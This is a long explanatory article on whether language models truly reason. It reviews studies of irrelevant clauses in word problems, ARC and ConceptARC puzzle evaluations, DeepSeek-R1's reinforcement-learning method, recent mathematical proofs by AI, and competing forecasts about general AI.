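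### Irrelevant clauses

The irrelevant clauses had a far larger effect, which Ivanova and co-authors confirmed was significant for every model. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

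Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, followed by the version that had it. Some models did no better, though a few of the weaker ones improved considerably. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the lack of improvement as a sign of a deeper failure of reasoning. But the prompt contained the correct pattern eight times, so a system that was good at matching patterns should have copied it. As ICLR Blogposts point out, the result might equally suggest that the models are bad at pattern-matching.

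Alternatively, the models may have treated the clauses as relevant because people rarely mention things for no reason. A reader might wonder whether Oliver threw the small kiwis away. In another question, a buyer plans to donate some of the bread and muffins, and it is arguable whether the donated items should count towards the cost. This defence doesn't cover every mistake. One question was about the total cost of school supplies at current prices, and included the fact that prices had been 10% lower the year before. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of the correct $291.

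An informal replication in March 2026 tried to separate ambiguous clauses from irrelevant ones. It tested GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. With all 945 included, accuracy fell about as much as in the Apple study. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the clauses and judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

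With 117 questions, chance can move a score of around 95% by about four points either way, so the replication can't rule out a small effect, but a fall of 30 points would have been obvious. The filter is a bigger worry, because it may have removed some of the most tempting distractions along with the unfair ones. It accepted a remark that some boys in a problem are brothers of some of the girls, which is unlikely to prompt a calculation, but rejected one about how much the same bags had held last season, which a careful reader would ignore. But a second AI judge accepted 36% of the clauses, about three times as many, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.6 was also answering questions with clauses it had written itself, which may have made them easier for it. Even so, the replication makes it doubtful that Apple's result, taken at face value, measures a failure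 to reason.

In June 2026, Mitchell used the kiwi problem again in *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, to illustrate how today's AI systems can do extremely well and then fail unexpectedly. Apple's finding is sound for the models it tested, but those models date from 2024.

### No consensus, and no human comparison

In her October 2024 essay, Mitchell wrote that sceptics treated the Apple paper as proof that language models lacked the reasoning ability claimed for them. Others thought its conclusion too strong and suspected that better prompts would solve the problems. She replied that when models did well on the original benchmark without special prompts, many people had called this proof of reasoning and had not asked for tests of robustness.

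She gave more weight to the objection that people might also make mistakes on the altered problems. She called it unfortunate that the Apple researchers had not tested people. She guessed that many would be affected but could overcome the difficulty by thinking carefully, much as she had argued in 2023. Without human scores, nobody can say how much of the models' drop in accuracy in 2024 came from weak reasoning rather than confusing questions.

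Mitchell saw no consensus on whether large language models can reason. Many papers showed what looked like sophisticated reasoning, while many others showed models relying too heavily on memorized patterns and failing on unfamiliar problems. She thought the dispute was good for the field because it drew attention to controlled experiments that measure more than accuracy.

She left open whether this reliance would doom approaches like o1. She described o1 as "directly trained on people's reasoning traces," but OpenAI, as McCoy and colleagues summarize its public account, described using reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The early evidence on her question was mixed. o1-preview handled irrelevant clauses better than any other model in the Apple study, but they still lowered its score by 15 points. It did almost as well on rare versions of familiar tasks as on common ones, but its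 accuracy on ciphers still depended heavily on how probable the answer was.

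## Reasoning models from o3 to 2026, and forecasts of general AI

Whether reasoning models can go beyond memorized patterns depends partly on how developers train them, and in 2024 outsiders knew little about that training. Mitchell had earlier described o1 as trained on people's reasoning traces, but in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, a newsletter post from December 2024, she presented this as only a presumption.

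### Training by checking answers

A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that depends much less on human reasoning traces. As its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the researchers took an ordinary language model and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, writing a chain of thought and then an answer. Correct answers earned a reward, and the training procedure compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

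advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. The researchers trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without worked examples, and it still learned to write long chains in which it rechecked its work. They first gave R1 itself thousands of example chains, partly to make its writing readable.

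DeepSeek showed that a model can improve greatly at mathematics without copying people's steps. But R1 did not learn to reason from scratch, because the language model it was built on had already learned from many human solutions. OpenAI may also have trained o1 differently. Pavel Izmailov, a member of Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted reinforcement learning, the kind of training DeepSeek used, encourages faithful chains of thought.

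### o3 and the ARC puzzles

Mitchell's December post was about o3, the successor to o1, and its scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). François Chollet, a computer scientist, created ARC in 2019 to measure how well people and machines adapt to new problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorized answers should help little.

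According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 ARC puzzles kept off the internet when it made 6 attempts at each, and 87.5% when it made 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5%. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. In his view, earlier language models store millions of small programs and fetch whichever one fits the prompt, so they fail when none fits. He thought o3 could combine these programs into a new one, written as a chain of thought, by searching through many possible chains. He was speculating, because he could not inspect o3. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought o3 might be just one language model writing text, with no separate search. Chollet also said that o3 was not general AI, because it still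 failed some very easy puzzles. He thought general AI would have arrived when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

Mitchell found o3's performance "quite amazing" but had two reservations. ARC had appealed to her because a solver should need almost no training on such puzzles and little computation, but o3 had been trained on them and had used a lot of computation. ARC Prize later estimated that o3 cost about $26 a puzzle with 6 attempts and $4,560 with 1,024. It had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. Mitchell cared more about whether o3 had found the abstractions that the puzzles were meant to test. She recalled a neural network that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved its paddle up by a few pixels, apparently because it had never learned what a paddle was. She wanted to see o3 tested on variations of the puzzles and on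 the same concepts in other settings.

### Right answers and intended rules

Mitchell's own group studied part of this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles with 480 test grids, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked the released version of o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. Team members judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

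In one puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and a human participant gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fits the examples only by coincidence, because the numbers are arbitrary labels for colours.

The table shows results for models with a moderate amount of reasoning and access to Python. The last column combines the rules that accompanied correct grids with those that accompanied incorrect ones.

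| Solver and form of the puzzle | Correct grids | Intended rule, among correct grids | Intended rule, all grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 14.4% |
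| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | Not collected |

When the grids were given as text, o3 got slightly more right than people did, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. Another 19% of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify; excluding those, 91% were the intended rule. Accuracy was also a poor measure of which model had understood more. o3 beat Claude by 20 points on text grids, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. When the grids were given as images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so their scores understated how much they had understood.

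Beger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with people. The models received text in which numbers stood for colours, while people saw only pictures. Nobody has checked whether people given the numbers would take the same shortcuts. A model can also arrive at an unintended rule without memorizing it. Gemini newly inferred its sorting rule from the examples, although the rule would not carry over to similar puzzles.

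A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to Mitchell's original question. The researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &, which leaves every puzzle's rule unchanged. On two runs of the original ARC's public evaluation puzzles, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The researchers suspect that training on ARC had made the model dependent on the usual digits. That is plausible, though strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read as a grid. In Lewis and Mitchell's earlier tests with grids of digits, switching to symbols had made little difference. GPT-5.2 has since been superseded, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best models now score on ARC-AGI-2.

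### One rule, five uses

Leading models now solve nearly all of the original ARC, and ARC Prize has added a third, interactive version. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) used the original to test whether a model that solves a puzzle can also use its rule in other ways. It set five further tests for each of 400 puzzles: writing a program for the rule, sorting valid examples from invalid ones, making up a new example, repairing a broken one, and working backwards from an output to a possible input.

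Five models from early 2026 solved 63% to 89% of the original puzzles, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of them. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on the original puzzles, 24 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6, but both models passed all five further tests on about 38%. On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

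Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than this calculation predicts because they tended to pass or fail several tests on the same puzzle. Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its wrong answer usually contradicted the program. This is largely true by definition, since a correct program will disagree with most wrong answers. Still, it means that a model can state a rule correctly in one session and misapply it in another.

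The study's largest gap is that nobody gave the five tests to people. Mitchell had pointed out the same lack of human testing in Apple's work on word problems. Two or three team members tried to produce the output grid for each new puzzle, and the team kept the puzzle if at least one of them succeeded. This shows that the puzzles are solvable, but not how often a person who solves one could also write a program for it or spot a subtly wrong example. To save money, the team also ran most of the models with little reasoning effort.

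*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) helps explain how a model can have a rule and still apply it unreliably. The study tested models with downloadable weights on 1,600 newly generated puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1%, so it evidently had a dependable rule for some puzzles and a partial or unreliable one for many others.

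Mondorf and colleagues also compared the model's internal states after it had read each puzzle's examples, and found that puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar states. In 73% of comparisons, two puzzles that shared an operation had more similar states than two that did not, where chance would give 50%. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. This suggests that the model represents something more abstract than the grids' appearance. They have not shown that the model uses these representations to reach its answers, and they did not test any leading proprietary model.

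Apple researchers had drawn a harsher conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles were large enough. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that this was wrong. He blamed a training quirk in now-obsolete models and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

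### Mathematics with no solution to recall

The results in mathematics suggest the opposite. The unit distance problem, posed by Paul Erdős, asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved this famous open problem in one attempt. According to Bubeck, as reported by Quanta Magazine, the model worked through its own chain of thought without software to check its steps. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of that chain.

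In November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

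Neither problem had an existing solution to memorize, which rules out the simplest memorization account, that a model matches a question to a stored answer. A checked proof is also more than plausible text. In Mitchell's 2023 terms, it is hard to describe these cases as anything but reasoning.

They are less decisive about how the reasoning works. Kambhampati, whose group found that a model did no worse with incorrect reasoning traces, suspects that these models do "approximate retrieval". On this account, they combine fragments that resemble steps in their training data, and do best where something can verify the result. That could produce a new proof from familiar parts. But as in the programming contest, much of the work is choosing and combining known techniques. If retrieval includes this, it is no longer clearly different from reasoning.

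The proofs also do not establish how reliable the models are. One success on an open problem does not show how many attempts failed, or whether the same model would apply a simple rule correctly ten times in a row. Alpöge guided much of the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof does not measure what Claude can do alone.

### Mitchell's view in 2026

Mitchell discussed the unit distance result with the mathematician Steven Strogatz in Quanta Magazine's podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (July 2026). She said she would never have dreamed AI could get this far by training on human language and images. She considered joining two unexpected ideas and getting something that works to be creative. She also wanted to know how many wrong paths the model had taken and how it recognized the right one. Douglas Lenat's discovery program, written decades earlier, also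 combined mathematical ideas, but most of its output was junk and a person had to find the good parts.

Strogatz reminded Mitchell that five years earlier she had said machines could not transfer their brilliance to other domains. She replied that the system they had discussed at the time played a single Atari game, while language models are "trained on everything". She said she no longer knew how to talk about transfer for such a model, especially in mathematics, where so much of human knowledge is available as text.

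This is a reasonable answer, but it makes her 2023 prediction about tasks unlike the training data hard to test. If nobody can say which tasks those are, people can always attribute a success to something in the data. Newly written puzzles and altered rules, which her group still uses, partly avoid this problem because the testers know what they changed.

Four months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Mitchell also asked whether success in mathematics would spread to other fields. She asked whether it might instead resemble 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and little followed elsewhere. The comparison is weak in that Deep Blue could only play chess, using a scoring function that people had written for the game, whereas OpenAI describes the model that solved the unit distance problem as general-purpose. But mathematics, like chess, offers a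 clear test of success, which strengthens the comparison. Mitchell and Strogatz agreed that most of science is more open-ended, with questions that nobody has formulated well and that no proof can settle.

Her other example was medicine, where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists. AI systems later beat doctors on benchmarks, but there is now a shortage of radiologists. She argued that a job is more than a series of well-defined tasks. In The Yale Review she had quoted Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

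### Forecasters on either side

Some forecasters now give mathematics much more weight than Mitchell does. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

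An obvious objection to Patel's forecast is that it commits Mitchell's first fallacy, treating progress in one domain as progress towards general AI. But the forecast has an intermediate step, in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to help build systems that could be better at everything else. Whether progress in mathematics predicts that step depends on how similar mathematics is to AI research. A computer can run a researcher's code and score an experiment, much as it can check a proof, but it is harder to score a decision about which experiment is worth running.

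In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make that difference central to their forecast. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect people and organizations to determine how quickly its effects occur. Their position is close to Mitchell's, though they accept more readily that the technology will be transformative.

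Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on open-ended tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

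These results support the claim by Kapoor and his co-authors that a gap exists, and they bear directly on Patel's forecast because the weaknesses are in research. They cannot show that the gap is growing, since that would require the same tasks and grading over several generations of models. Also, 82% is not obviously far from an employee's standard. Patel's forecast allows a couple of years for models to reach that standard in AI research. Kapoor and his co-authors would expect the last part of that progress to be slow, because nobody has a way to check automatically whether a research question is good.
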